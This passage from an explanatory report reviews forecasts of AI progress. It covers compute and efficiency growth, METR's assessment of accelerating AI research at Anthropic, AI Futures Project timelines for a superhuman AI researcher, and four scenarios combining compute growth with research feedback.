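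The other method is to let a model work longer on each problem. This improves its answers, but the developer pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model. Ord thinks capability gained this way can become too expensive to be useful. A benchmark that ignores cost wouldn't show this, so he expected METR's horizons to keep rising for a while. He also notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so benchmarks may overstate progress on other tasks. The gap between METR's tasks and real research at OpenAI is consistent with that concern.

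OpenAI argues that more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for the extra compute. If a model is worth only the wages it saves, this isn't enough. A model that completes a two-hour task saves twice the wages of one that completes a one-hour task, so the added value covers the cost only if the cost no more than doubles. But a model that finishes a whole project without supervision may be worth much more than the hours it saves.

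Ord thinks scaling might matter about half as much as it used to, but he doesn't claim that progress will stop or that its pace will halve. He also thinks someone could find a new way to use compute. He expected only a little slowing in 2026, and the main measures of capability haven't shown any so far. His forecast for 2027 remains untested.

### A model in which AI does part of the research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model that includes both slower compute growth and AI research, and simulates a leading developer's effective compute over time. The model is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier 2025 scenario in which AI fully automates programming and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at almost all intellectual work) during 2027.

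In this model, software progress depends on coding labour, compute for experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Human and AI coders both add to coding labour. Growth in compute and human labour can slow in the model because of limits on investment, chip production, energy and recruitment.

As AI automates coding, researchers can set up experiments faster, but this helps less as compute for running them becomes scarce. Research taste has no such limit in the model, because choosing better experiments makes each one more valuable. If taste doubles the value of an average experiment, the same chips produce twice as much useful research. Progress can keep speeding up on fixed compute if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until the developer gets more chips. The group's simulations include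 both outcomes.

The AI Futures model differs from the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker mainly in that the value of a given amount of experimental compute depends on who plans the experiments. This is more realistic, but taste in choosing experiments is hard to measure, and the group describes some of the model's inputs as intuitive guesses.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simpler way to forecast when AI will automate coding. They take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one, and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimate was a twofold speed-up in August 2026, with the remainder doubling every five months. He expected a company to prefer losing its human programmers to losing its AI once the speed-up reached about 20-fold. The remainder takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so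 the forecast is the spring of 2028.

The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, its new model put the median date for full automation of coding at 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in its earlier model. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They also expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress, before counting any help from AI.

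### The pace observed in 2026

The best public evidence doesn't show AI progress slowing down or accelerating further in 2026. The top score among released models on Epoch AI's capabilities index has kept rising in a straight line, at 14 points a year.

Progress inside Anthropic does seem to have sped up. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and found that scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covers unreleased models, which helps explain why the public record looks different. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that without these models, the data could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos instead of a lasting change in pace.

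The result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

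Researchers also disagree about the cause of the current acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Both could be partly right if Anthropic spent much more on experiments and staff without increasing its training compute any faster. If the supply of compute tightened, an acceleration that came from more experimental compute would fade, while one that came from better research judgment might continue.

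The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure from a few months earlier. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, doubling research productivity is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration only if it takes a gain of less than about five points on the capabilities index. But self-reports are weak evidence of whether that condition is met.

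Anthropic has been more cautious. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In September, the company had found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. METR's interval includes values above and below two, so the data don't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

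Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate analysis by the company within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Forecasts before and after METR's assessment

METR's assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecast more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, this speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the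 world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing research benefit of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
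| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall before the slowdown in OpenAI's spending projection, so if they are right, compute growth will slow too late to prevent full automation of AI research. But the methods are less independent than they appear in the table, because they rely heavily on data from one company. The model also failed to predict the evidence that now drives the forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion, so selecting the simulations that match this evidence doesn't show that the model explains the acceleration correctly.

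Other observers have also moved their forecasts earlier, though more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Nobody has measured the compounding over a long enough period.

Forecasters surveyed before these developments thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In a pilot survey published by METR (2025), eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions, gave a median of 8%. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grows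 15-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 11 million in six years.

Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow faster and saw post-training as the most likely source of an acceleration. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the median forecasts would rise to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Success on day-long tasks would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it.

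The survey was small, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Its baseline period also ended before reasoning models appeared. If progress in that period was slower than in 2024 and 2025, a company improving at twice its 2024–2025 pace could be closer to the threefold mark than it seems, although it would have to sustain that pace for two years.

### Four cases

How much the current acceleration would help if compute growth slowed depends on where the extra efficiency comes from. Suppose that compute historically grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a total of 3.9 doublings of effective compute a year. If AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast but training compute is growing no faster than before, efficiency must provide 4.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6.

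If compute growth then fell to 1.7-fold a year, as the IEA's electricity projection implies, it would provide 0.8 doublings a year. If efficiency growth fell in the same proportion, as in the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the total would be 2.2 doublings a year, or 0.6 times the historical pace. If AI kept finding improvements as quickly as before, the total would be 5.1 doublings a year, or 1.3 times the historical pace. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and its compute was still growing.

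In the table, feedback is strong if it can produce self-sustaining acceleration. Some forecasters named in it support a case only under certain conditions.

| Compute growth | Research feedback | What happens to AI progress | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Weak | It continues at roughly the recent public pace of 14 index points a year, with temporary bursts when new methods appear. | Epoch AI expects the growth of compute to continue through 2030. Cunningham and colleagues found the feedback too weak in September 2026, but strengthening. |
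| Fast | Strong | It speeds up from year to year, and AI could take over AI research before compute growth slows. | Lifland and colleagues expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. |
| Slow | Weak | It falls to between a third and 0.6 times the historical pace, and difficult milestones arrive years later. | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker project this from about 2028. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 but gives no rate. |
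| Slow | Strong | It speeds up despite the shortage of chips, until software improvements become too hard to find or experiments too scarce. | Eth and Davidson consider it at least decently likely once AI can do all AI research. |
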